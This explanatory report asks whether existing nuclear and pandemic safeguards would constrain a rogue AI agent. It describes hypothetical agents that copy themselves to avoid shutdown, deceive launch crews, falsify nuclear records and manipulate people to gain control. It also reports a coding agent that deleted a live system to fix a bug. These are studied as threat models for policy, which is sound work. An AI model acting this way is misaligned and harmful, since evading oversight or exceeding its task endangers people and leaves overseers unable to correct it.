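# Can existing institutional safeguards against nuclear and pandemic threats extend to rogue AI agents?

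## What the question asks

States and international bodies maintain safeguards against nuclear war and pandemics, such as treaties, inspections, locks on warheads, controls on materials and systems for spotting outbreaks. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", and many well-known AI researchers signed it. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2023), four AI scientists writing in the magazine Noema, replied that an AI would have to get past many obstacles, most of them controlled by people, before it could kill on that scale. Part of the dispute since then is whether the safeguards against the two older risks would also hold back an AI system that acts against human wishes.

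An AI agent is a program that can act as well as answer. It can run code, send messages, spend money and work through long tasks with little supervision. If an agent came to pursue an aim its operators never intended, and a nuclear weapon would serve that aim, it could try to fire or steal one of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold, or to build its own. Firing one would require getting past launch crews, authorisation codes and command systems that governments try to keep separate from the public internet. Stealing one would require getting past soldiers and vaults, and building one would require enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments lock up and account for.

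If the agent tried to obtain a pathogen instead, it would encounter laboratory managers, culture collections that check who is ordering, and companies that make custom DNA, many but not all of which check orders against lists of dangerous sequences. It would also need a person or a well-equipped robot to do the lab work. If an outbreak still started, public health agencies would try to detect and stop it.

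Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, studied cases of this sort with an engineer and a mathematician. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), he lists four things an AI would need to wipe out humanity: the objective of doing so, control over the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough, and the ability to keep operating with no people left to support it. Guards and inspectors affect the AI's physical control and its ability to hide. The team asked only about extinction, which is a very high bar. It judged that some people would probably survive even if every nuclear warhead were launched, but that a combination of engineered pathogens might kill nearly everyone. Killing millions would require less of an AI. In particular, it would not need to be able to outlive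 its human helpers.

### Two meanings of "extend"

People who ask whether the safeguards "extend" to AI agents may mean either of two things.

People who say existing safeguards extend to rogue AI agents may mean that the safeguards already keep the means of causing a catastrophe away from any actor, including an AI. On this view, no new safeguards are needed. Richards and colleagues reason this way. They grant that a superintelligent AI with autonomous control over weapons of mass destruction could in theory kill large numbers of people, but argue that governments decide whether any system gets such control and that the public can object before one does.

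Or they may mean that governments should build similar institutions for the AI agents themselves, with inspectors to look for rogue agents much as others look for undeclared enrichment plants, licences for the data centres that agents run on, and emergency crews who can shut an agent down. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) proposes an international monitoring body to detect AI systems outside human control, and its interviewees included specialists in non-proliferation intelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) borrows instead from nuclear deterrence. In its "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", named after the cold war's mutual assured destruction, rival states deter one another's most dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage. Because this deterrence acts on governments, it would restrain an agent already at large only indirectly.

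Either arrangement can succeed where the other fails. Imagine an agent that has copied itself onto rented servers in several countries, where no authority can find all the copies. Containment has failed, but the agent still has no plutonium or virus because the vaults and laboratories stayed secure. It can commit fraud or attack a power grid, but it cannot start a nuclear war. Now imagine that a DNA supplier has stopped screening its orders, so anyone with a credit card can buy the parts of a dangerous virus. The safeguard on the pathogen has failed, but a monitoring body notices the agent's unusual traffic, and its hosting company shuts it down before it places an order. A human terrorist could still use that supplier. Proof that the warheads are secure is therefore no evidence that anyone could find and stop a loose agent, or vice versa.

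### Rogue agents, misuse and loss of control

A rogue AI agent is an AI system that takes consequential actions nobody authorised, in pursuit of an aim its operators did not intend. Yoshua Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* defines a "potentially rogue AI" more broadly, as any autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans, so a system can qualify before it has done anything wrong. The narrower definition suits a discussion of guards because they encounter an agent only once it acts.

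In misuse, by contrast, a person directs the AI to do harm. Bollinger and colleagues distinguish the two by the threat actor, which is the human in misuse and the AI system itself in loss of control, so far as an AI can be called an actor. The difference matters for safeguards because a terrorist with an AI adviser still has a body, a bank account and perhaps a fear of prison, and police forces have long experience with such people. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), an analysis of American defence planning, argues that a powerful rogue system might be impossible to deter or threaten. That might considerably weaken a treaty that relies on the threat of sanctions, though it would not weaken a physical barrier such as a vault door.

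The line between threats from people and threats from rogue agents is not always clear. An agent that hires a laboratory technician under a false name is acting through a person. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that people might deliberately release highly autonomous systems. A human decision would then start the threat, but no human would direct what followed.

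Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is difficult or impossible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a slightly stricter definition, under which regaining control must be "extremely costly or impossible". It names three conditions for loss of control. The system must have capabilities that could undermine human control and a propensity to use them that way, and people must have deployed it where it has access and opportunity. Locks on weapons and pathogens limit access but do not change a system's capabilities or propensities. The *Singapore Consensus* also includes cases in which people cede control to AI systems without any resistance from the AI, and the security of warheads has little bearing on those cases.

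A single term for everything from a nuisance to extinction is awkward, and Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, divide it up. Working at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, they placed twelve scenarios from the literature on two axes: severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun). They arrived at three degrees, with boundaries that they call inexact:

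- *Deviation*: some harm or inconvenience, relatively easy to contain, and below the economic threshold at which US agencies count an event as national in scale.
- *Bounded loss of control*: great damage or suffering that people can contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control*: harm of the greatest severity that is also permanent, such as the extinction of humanity.

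In a mild example from December 2025, a coding agent at the cloud company Amazon Web Services was asked to fix a routine bug, deleted the live system to rebuild it, and caused a 13-hour outage, according to Bollinger and colleagues. The operators had set the goal but had not expected the method, so this looks like a deviation but not quite a case of a rogue agent. If an agent caused a nuclear detonation or an engineered epidemic, that would be at least a bounded loss of control.

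Severity and persistence can also vary separately. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, points out that an AI that nobody can ever bring back under control would not always cause extinction or even catastrophe. Any claim that safeguards "constrain" rogue agents should therefore specify how much. Safeguards might, for example, keep a bounded event from becoming a strict one and still let a great many people die.

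### Superintelligence and takeoff

A rogue agent need not be cleverer than people. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) follow the philosopher Nick Bostrom in defining superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains, and they stress that these include planning, persuasion and manipulation. Richards and colleagues find it too reductive to treat performance on a set of tasks as a full measure of human intelligence, but they assume for the sake of argument that a superintelligence is possible.

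Takeoff is the rise of AI from roughly human level to far greater capability. The best-known reason to expect a fast one comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an intelligence explosion, in which a machine improves its own design, becomes a better designer as a result, and repeats the process. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, which is too short for institutions to observe it, agree on a response and carry it out. A slow takeoff lasts years or decades, which leaves time for at least some of these steps.

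Even in a slow takeoff, with capability growing over ten years, a single agent might do its damage in an afternoon. Gruetzemacher notes that some kinds of loss of control could unfold faster than human decision cycles. *Scenario: malign AI agents control the future* (2024), by the research group AI Impacts, describes the general worry that faster change leaves people less able to understand events, respond to problems and prepare, until in the extreme they have no part in what happens. AI Impacts calls the argument only suggestive and adds that it seems to support concern about a wide range of technologies.

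### Passive and active safeguards

A passive safeguard is a barrier that works without anyone noticing a danger or deciding to act, such as a fence round a swimming pool that protects a small child while everyone is asleep. An active safeguard, such as a lifeguard, works only if someone sees the trouble and responds in time. A nuclear weapon with no network connection has passive protection against a remote intruder, while inspections and outbreak responses are active safeguards. Every active safeguard has a response lag, the time from the start of a dangerous event to effective action against it.

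Gruetzemacher makes a similar division for AI. Some measures, such as hardware that will not operate without a cryptographic key, rest on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligent system could not get around. Others contain an incident after it has begun. Automatic circuit-breakers, which he compares to the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor, fall in between because they need no human decision at the moment of danger but do need a sensor to detect the problem. Even a passive barrier is not permanent, because people have to maintain it and someone with the key can open it.

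Four international institutions come up throughout the dispute:

- The Non-Proliferation Treaty commits states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them, and the five nuclear powers it recognises to pursue disarmament.
- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites and checks records of nuclear material, so as to detect any diversion to weapons.
- The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, and has no inspectorate.
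- The World Health Organization (WHO) receives reports of outbreaks from governments and coordinates the international response.

All four deal with governments, so their effect on an AI agent would come mostly through the vaults, laws and laboratories that governments oversee.

### The argument in steps

The case for confidence in the existing safeguards comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

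1. To cause a catastrophe, a rogue agent needs means that people guard.
2. The guards work against any actor, including an AI.
3. The guards work in time.
4. Therefore the safeguards can constrain rogue agents.

The same structure applies to new institutions aimed at the agents, with the agent's own needs taking the place of the weapons. Gruetzemacher lists data centres, networks, power, factories and robots as things an uncontrolled AI would depend on to operate at global scale. Each might contain a chokepoint, meaning a scarce material, service or authorisation that any actor must obtain to cause a given harm, and that somebody can therefore guard.

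Some critics object to premise 1 for reasons unrelated to speed. A reply in the discussion of the LessWrong forum post *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that whoever already controls a population can kill it by ordinary means, as the perpetrators of past genocides did with low technology. Vermeer himself found another route. A few hundred megatons of certain industrial gases, far more potent than carbon dioxide, would heat the planet beyond human survival, though an AI would have to hide production on that scale from international monitoring. Premise 1 therefore looks too strong as a claim about every possible catastrophe, but it is much more plausible as a claim about nuclear weapons and pathogens.

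The fast-takeoff argument counts directly against premise 3, and also against premise 2 if the takeoff ends in superintelligence. On premise 2, Swoboda and colleagues examine the reply that many checkpoints, stages at which people could still intervene, lie between a superintelligence and disaster. They find the later checkpoints unconvincing. If people denied such a system access to weapons, it could break in through undiscovered software flaws, and if they tried to switch it off, it might already have copied itself. If the same talent for deception got an agent past the launch crew, the DNA supplier and the inspector, several barriers would have failed for a single reason, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Gruetzemacher answers that defenders need not outsmart the system where physical limits block it. An agent cannot hack a weapon that isn't connected to anything, so it would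 have to persuade or deceive the people who hold the keys. Much of the disagreement over premise 2 is about whether it could.

Premise 3 fails if AI capability climbs from human level to far beyond it within weeks, because inspectors, treaty conferences and outbreak teams would all take longer than that to respond. New institutions for AI agents are even more exposed to this objection, since someone would have to build them before the climb began. The objection doesn't apply to passive safeguards, such as barriers, because they don't need time to respond. Anyone arguing from a fast takeoff would have to challenge premise 2 instead, by showing that an agent at the end of the climb could get through the barrier or persuade someone to open it.

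## The case that guarding the weapons constrains the AI

A computer program cannot burn, poison or infect anyone until it controls something physical. The strongest version of the case for relying on existing safeguards rests only on the claim that every route to mass death requires objects that people guard. An agent that cannot obtain those objects cannot carry out its plan, however good the plan is, so the case does not depend on predicting what an AI will aim at or how capable it will become.

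Swoboda and colleagues quote two shorter, popular versions of the argument. The psychologist Steven Pinker imagined a malevolent and tamperproof "Doomsday Computer" and offered a simple remedy, "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice a computer trying to exterminate them and turn it off. By 2023 Schmidt had changed his view and told a business conference that AI posed an existential risk, although he was thinking more of malicious users than of a superintelligence. His earlier remark is little help against malicious users, because they would not want to turn the computer off.

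Richards and colleagues also argue that an AI depends on people to supply its electricity and to build and repair its chips and data centres. They expect a superintelligence to recognise this and preserve humanity, much as people have reason to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen. Only a fully automated economy would end the dependence, and people could reconsider at each of the many steps towards one. Dependence is a weaker restraint than physical security, because it works only on a system that plans ahead and whose aims require it to keep running. It also protects humanity as a whole better than it protects any particular million people, since power stations could probably keep running through an epidemic that killed one person in a hundred.

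### The five checkpoints

Swoboda and colleagues turn this line of thought into a formal argument, which they present as a plausible reconstruction and do not pin on any one writer. The opening premise is that a superintelligent AI would have to pass several distinct checkpoints before it could threaten humanity. They list five, each of which gives people something to decide or do:

1. whether to build a superintelligent AI at all;
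2. whether to give up control over the resources it needs to exist and function;
3. whether to develop a fully automated economy;
4. whether to grant it access to weapons of mass destruction or the means of biological warfare;
5. whether to shut it down once it begins to pose a threat.

Another premise is that people have a chance to intervene at any checkpoint they reach. The conclusion is that humans can prevent the catastrophe by making good decisions. Guards on warheads and pathogens matter mainly at the checkpoint about access to weapons, so the argument as a whole could still hold if those guards failed.

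Much of the argument's appeal is that the AI has to get past every checkpoint, while people have to stop it at only one. If, purely for illustration, each of five checkpoints had an even chance of stopping the AI and the outcomes were independent, the AI would get past all five about 3 per cent of the time. But if a single ability, such as skill at deception, decided the outcome at all five, it would get through half the time. The argument also treats an opportunity to intervene as the ability to prevent the harm, but a sentry fooled by a convincing impostor has the opportunity and doesn't know to use it.

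Swoboda and colleagues dispute the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists. They think it would probably find resources without human help, for instance by trading on financial markets. It could impersonate officials with better versions of today's deepfakes. It could also embed itself so deeply in power grids and payment systems that switching it off would do serious damage, or threaten such damage to deter people from trying. The word "grant" is therefore too narrow for the checkpoint about weapons, because a system might obtain access without anyone's permission.

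They see more promise in the decision whether to build a superintelligence, but that decision requires people to recognise a dangerous system in advance and cooperate to stop it. AI models have gained new abilities without much warning, and competing companies have reasons to play down the risk. When an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause, none of the leading laboratories joined.

Their objection to the later checkpoints depends heavily on the definition of superintelligence. A system that outperforms people at nearly everything also outperforms them at burglary and fraud. For an agent below that level, someone has to show that it has each ability separately. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. According to Axios, they would have to become much better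 at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, reaching real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios also notes recent cases of agents acting autonomously and maliciously, so weaker systems can misbehave, but it is unclear how far they can get.

Breaking into computers probably requires the least intelligence. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that automated tools have been "superhuman" at finding software flaws for years. One example is the fuzzer, a program that feeds other software odd input until something breaks and is nowhere near superintelligent. An agent could therefore gain illegitimate access to networks, bank accounts and perhaps internet-connected factories long before it could outthink people in general.

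But a stolen password does not open a freezer of virus samples or give access to an offline launch system. For those, the agent would have to deceive or bribe someone, as human swindlers do. So the objection holds for weaker agents wherever the barrier is software or depends on one gullible person, but it is much less convincing where the agent would have to fool several people who must each handle a physical object.

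### RAND's extinction study

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), by Vermeer's team at RAND, is the most systematic attempt to work out what an AI would have to do to cause human extinction. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to refute it by finding one convincing scenario. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that the team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. The team also doubted that forecasters' estimates of AI extinction risk, which often run from 0 to 10 per cent by 2100, were a good guide for policy. It examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and the deliberate heating of the climate.

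The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the study, describes three routes the team considered for nuclear weapons. A government might deliberately include AI in its nuclear decision-making. An AI might deceive the people making those decisions with propaganda about an adversary or with falsified technical data and warning signals. Or it might take control without authority, most likely through computer networks, in a future where safeguards had weakened. The team found no plausible way for any of these to cause extinction.

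That finding supports the safeguards less than it first appears to, because Vermeer's reasons have little to do with locks or launch crews. Even an AI that could fire all of the world's warheads would have too few to target everyone directly. Detonating them over the places with the most to burn would raise less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all usable farmland. These calculations would hold even if every lock had failed. The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on extinction threats, makes a similar point in its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It says the study treats both deception and unauthorised control as serious risks, and stops short of calling them existential only because a single nuclear winter would probably leave survivors.

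The team's standard is hard for a pathogen to meet. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To get below that, a pathogen would have to leave fewer than about one person in a million alive. Even if a combination of engineered pathogens came close, the AI would then have to hunt down communities that had isolated themselves.

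An AI would need human helpers or generally capable robots to acquire, design, process, weaponise and release the pathogens, and then to follow up. As the helpers died, the power supply and data centres would "almost certainly" shut down, and the AI with them. The team could not determine whether such an attack was a likely extinction risk, and would not rule it out. Safeguards do matter here, because a supplier or laboratory could refuse to help or raise the alarm at several of these steps.

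The most likely refutation of the hypothesis involves potent industrial greenhouse gases, which persist for hundreds or thousands of years. Extinction would require a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people produce in a year. The study calls this a true extinction threat and a "potential falsification" of its hypothesis, though it says an AI's contribution is unclear. These gases are not locked in vaults as plutonium is. The main safeguard is an active one, and therefore less dependable, because somebody would have to notice the factories and stop them.

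The study also considers combined threats. A pathogen would not need to stay more than 99 per cent lethal if nuclear strikes then hit the places where survivors had gathered, and a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Even so, the team concluded that none of the three technologies would plausibly cause extinction unless someone was trying to cause it.

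The difference between extinction and catastrophe matters more for existing safeguards than any single number in the study. A disease that killed 1 per cent of humanity would kill about 80 million people but fall far short of RAND's standard, which is extinction.

To cause a catastrophe on the scale of tens of millions of deaths, an agent would need only two of the four capabilities on Vermeer's list, physical control and the ability to deceive. Guards and inspectors can affect both. The agent would not have to outlive its human helpers or aim for extinction, since a war might follow from a deception it began for another purpose. RAND's result therefore implies that preventing such a catastrophe depends more heavily on safeguards, because the two requirements they cannot affect would no longer constrain the agent.

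RAND experts have disagreed about how reassuring human resilience is. In a panel discussion covered by The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet*, two thought AI was not currently an irreversible threat, and one cited humanity's long record of survival. Two others saw a threat to humanity's future and stressed that extinction is not the only catastrophe AI could cause.

The method also has a weakness, because a team that fails to find a scenario may have shown that none exists or may only have reached the limits of its imagination. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the general point that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. The Existential Risk Observatory objects that the RAND team gave no reason why an advanced AI should confine itself to three technologies, and that the team was in effect trying to predict the choices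 of something far cleverer than itself.

One commenter on the Observatory's post thought this argument was too easy to make. The commenter argued that even a superhuman system would have a limited set of tools for causing mass extinction, so a critic ought to name one that RAND had missed. That seems a fair demand for agents at or near human level, because people can list most of their options. But for a superintelligence, critics would have to name tools that the Observatory says nobody can identify.

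### An AI that takes control first

The Observatory's main reply is that RAND measured the wrong thing, because people who seize power seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940 German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam, killing about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. The Observatory calculates that the deaths that caused this loss of control amounted to about 0.01 per cent of the population. An AI that gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method it chose. A defender of this view adds in the comments that such an AI would be in no hurry, since it would have billions of years.

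If that is right, most of the obstacles RAND found would shrink. The AI would no longer need to hide its factories or race to reach isolated villages before its data centres failed. It could first have people build robots to maintain the data centres. The safeguards on weapons might also end up working for the AI. Soldiers at a warhead store obey their government, so if the government obeyed an AI, they would be guarding the weapons on the AI's behalf.

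The reply starts from an AI that already has control, however, and the Rotterdam example suggests that gaining control is harder than the Observatory allows. Germany had an army inside the Netherlands and enough aircraft to bomb another city the next day. The Dutch could see that the threat was real, and they gave in. An AI with no warheads, pathogens or army would need another way to coerce people, such as cutting off their electricity or money.

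The Observatory suggests that an AI might use softer methods, such as manipulating people's beliefs through hacked news and social media until they did not resist, or robbing banks and cryptocurrency exchanges and hiring the help it needed. The Observatory concedes that all this is speculative. Still, the reply shows that securing warheads and laboratories would not by itself keep people in charge. Those safeguards would block the quickest ways to kill or intimidate a population but leave several slower ways to take control.

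### Whether intelligence is an overwhelming advantage

Both the objection about illegitimate access and the scenario of an AI taking control depend on the idea that a sufficiently intelligent system can get round almost any obstacle. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that intelligence works like this. She compares Alice, a genius in the stone age, with Bob, an average twenty-first-century American. Alice may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob can do this because other people accumulated knowledge, and because markets, banks and communications let him use it. On this view, an AI that was merely cleverer than any single person would be in Alice's position until society gave it access to such resources.

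Grace's example of weapons development is directly relevant to the safeguards. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the century's great mathematicians. Grace concludes that people should not expect a system somewhat smarter than a human to produce better weapons alone. Much of the project's labour also went into plants for making uranium and plutonium, which would have been needed however intelligent the scientists were.

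If an AI's power depends on its place in society, people can withhold it. An AI without legal rights, wages or a position of authority would be at a disadvantage in trade and politics, and the money it earned would normally go to its owners. Grace also notes that greater intelligence does not always bring power, since elephants are much cleverer than gnats and do not rule them. She adds that people may hesitate to rely on systems whose values they cannot check, and that people with good AI tools may be nearly as capable as an independent agent at large, important tasks.

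Perhaps the most relevant of Grace's doubts for someone guarding a vault is about headroom, the room to improve on human performance. Noughts and crosses has none, since a careful child can already play it perfectly. If talking a guard into opening a door were similar, a superintelligence would do little better than an experienced fraudster. But Grace expects a lot of headroom in competitive tasks, where success depends on being better than the opponent, and deceiving a guard looks like one of these. She guesses there is a lot of headroom overall.

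She also limits her argument to AI systems at around human level. She gives reasons to expect that they would not destroy the world immediately, but does not extend this claim to superintelligence. She thinks AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing humanity's stock of knowledge and at coordinating, and she allows that a large group of them might make great progress together. Thousands of copies of a capable agent, sharing what they learned, would have some of the advantages she attributes to societies. They would still have no uranium, so her case is strongest when combined with physical barriers.

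### Defences downstream of the model

Many AI safety proposals focus on the model itself, either on how it is trained or on who may have it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor would direct more of the effort at the steps between a model's output and actual harm. They treat AI as a powerful general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, and one of their main defences is resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

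Their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute explains why the nuclear precedent is only partly encouraging. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons were enormously costly but at least somewhat enforceable, because it is hard to build a bomb without enriched uranium. They see no equivalent bottleneck for AI, because the core techniques are well known, rivals can match the leading systems within months, and developers publish capable models for anyone to download. A policy that relied on keeping AI out of the wrong hands would have a single point of failure, and one discovery that made models cheaper to train could defeat it.

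A biological attack, by contrast, takes many more steps once the attacker has the information. The attacker has to obtain materials, get access to specialised equipment and have the practical know-how that written instructions leave out. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of orders for synthetic biology and closer tracking of dangerous materials. They would also have trusted experts use AI to try to defeat these controls, to find the gaps. These measures help whether or not an AI is involved in an attack.

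Kapoor and Narayanan are writing about misuse, and some parts of their argument apply to rogue agents better than others. It applies well to defences that check what is being requested rather than who is requesting it. A company that refuses to make a dangerous DNA sequence blocks both terrorists and AIs. The need for practical know-how is a less certain barrier because an AI may acquire it, though the agent would still need a person to do the laboratory work. Police investigation carries over worst, because an agent that hired an unwitting technician could continue after police caught the technician.

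Advocates of controls on models reply that some outputs are harmful in themselves and that developers can prevent those most efficiently. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* contrasts this argument with the criticism that such controls hold back useful applications while doing little to prevent harm. It finds that criticism largely compelling.

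The better place for a defence probably depends on the route to harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control as separate risks and traces each from the first hazard to the final damage to find suitable interventions. An attack using a pathogen requires many physical steps at which a supplier or laboratory could block it. An agent spreading across computer networks passes through far fewer such steps, so prevention depends more on whoever trains and runs the model.

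Networks do have downstream defences, and Kapoor and Narayanan are fairly optimistic about them. Attackers and defenders had the same automated tools for finding flaws, and defenders gained more because they had deeper access to their own systems. But Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that 15-year-olds could once bring down leading shopping sites, and they expect the transition to more capable AI to be rough as well. They name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended. An agent seeking leverage over people without touching a warhead would find some of its best targets on that list.

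They call the American government's record on resilience so far "underwhelming". Resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and they think decades of accumulated veto points have left the government bad at all three.

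## What nuclear safeguards would stop

If guarding physical objects can stop a rogue agent at all, it should work for nuclear weapons, because nobody can build one without enriched uranium or plutonium. Governments protect these materials and the finished weapons with several layers of safeguards. They designed them to stop other governments, terrorists and disloyal soldiers, but some of these safeguards work equally well against software.

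### Counting the material

IAEA inspectors check that the nuclear material a government has declared is still where it should be, while each government is responsible for guarding its own material. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material. Each plant records what arrives and leaves, and inspectors compare these records with the government's reports, measure samples of the material, and check cameras and seals.

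Inspectors have to decide how much missing material matters. The IAEA uses the "significant quantity", which its 2022 safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20 per cent uranium-235). Both figures allow for losses in manufacture.

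They also have to decide how often to look, which depends on the "conversion time", the time someone would need to turn stolen or diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. The 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary sets out matching "timeliness goals", the target times for detecting the sudden loss of a significant quantity.

| Starting material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
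|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, as oxides or other unirradiated compounds | The same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, inside irradiated reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

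An alarm is most useful before the bomb parts are ready, so the IAEA tries to make its detection time roughly equal to the conversion time. The two match least well in the most dangerous case, because someone starting with plutonium metal could finish the parts in 10 days, while the detection goal is a month. The IAEA may also extend these default goals in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared material, and it now plans its inspections state by state.

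The conversion times are deliberately pessimistic, however. They exclude transport and final assembly, and are based on a thief who already has every workshop, has practised with substitute metals, and has built and tested the rest of the bomb. A government might meet these conditions in secret, but an agent with no territory, and only the staff it could hire or deceive, would have to start by acquiring the workshops. Thinking quickly would speed up its design work much more than the chemistry and machining.

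Missing plutonium shows up in the count no matter who took it, so inspectors do not need to suspect an AI to notice the loss. An agent that had broken into a plant's computers could falsify the plant's records, but the IAEA already assumes that governments will try this. It also expects them to tamper with cameras, borrow material from another plant during an inspection, or replace real fuel assemblies with dummies. Borrowing material and installing dummies require lorries and people. Inspectors catch many false records by measuring the material, though they cannot measure everything. In 2001 the IAEA planned its sampling to give either a 90 per cent or a 20 per cent chance of detecting a diversion, depending on how thorough a check it wanted.

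The accounting has two larger weaknesses. First, the IAEA relies on the risk of early detection to deter governments, which have an economy and a territory to lose. An agent may have nothing comparable to lose, although its human helpers would.

The other is coverage. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises offer a list of facilities, and the IAEA chooses some to inspect. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA's conclusions covered only "selected facilities" in those five countries, and only the items under specific agreements in India, Israel and Pakistan. The system doesn't cover warheads or most of the material that governments have set aside for them. An agent seeking the largest stocks would therefore have to get past national guards, but probably not international inspectors.

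### Locks, crews and isolated networks

An agent that stole or fired a finished weapon would not have to do the chemistry needed to make one. The details of how governments prevent this are secret and differ between countries, but the main principles are well known.

A permissive action link is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. Some designs disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. Intelligence is of little use against such a lock. With a hypothetical code of six random digits and a limit of ten attempts, a superintelligence would have the same 1-in-100,000 chance of guessing the code as anyone else. It would have to get the code from the people or systems that hold it.

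The two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a weapon or to carry out a critical step alone. It works well against a single disloyal or blackmailed officer. If an AI agent had a one-in-ten chance of corrupting any given officer, it would have a one-in-a-hundred chance of corrupting both, if the two chances were independent. But a convincing forgery of a launch order might fool both officers at once, because both have trained to obey genuine orders. The code that authenticates the order protects against this common-cause failure, and a second officer adds little.

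Air-gapping a launch system, or isolating it from outside networks, stops an agent from reaching it directly. But isolated systems still need repairs, spare parts and software updates, any of which might carry malicious code. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010, reached computers with no internet connection, most likely on USB drives. An attacker could therefore still hack an isolated weapon, but would need someone to carry the code in, knowingly or not.

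In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a state with far better AI could not reliably destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a first strike. His reasons include isolation, the complexity of the task and the impossibility of testing it in the real world. The lack of a rehearsal would hamper a rogue agent too, since a failed break-in could alert the defenders. Some of Fearon's other points, such as decoys and alternative delivery systems, don't apply to rogue agents, because they protect a country's ability to retaliate but would not stop someone from firing a weapon without authority.

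In a February 2026 statement, the European Leadership Network (2026) called for stronger "fail-safe" measures against unauthorised, accidental or mistaken nuclear use. It urged the five recognised nuclear powers to consider endorsing them jointly.

### Promises of human control

None of these barriers would help if a government gave an AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024), an official Chinese summary echoed the White House's account, but it was unclear whether further talks would follow.

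By July 2026 all five recognised nuclear powers had made some commitment to human control, and India and Pakistan had issued similar statements, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The United States has put a version of its commitment into law. The association's list has no entry for Israel or North Korea. It also found no agreed definitions and no active discussions among the major nuclear states about how to enforce the principle.

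"Human control" can mean that a human is "in the loop", so a weapon does not engage a target until a person authorises it. It can also mean that a human is "on the loop", so the system acts unless a person intervenes. A fast system might then finish before anyone could stop it.

The newest commitment is vaguer. After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he refers once to "any military decisions" and once only to a "major military operation". A nuclear launch would surely qualify under either wording, but a cyberattack that led to one might not. China's official news agency, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military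 Situations* (2026), reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to cooperate in keeping AI under human control. Neither government has publicly explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

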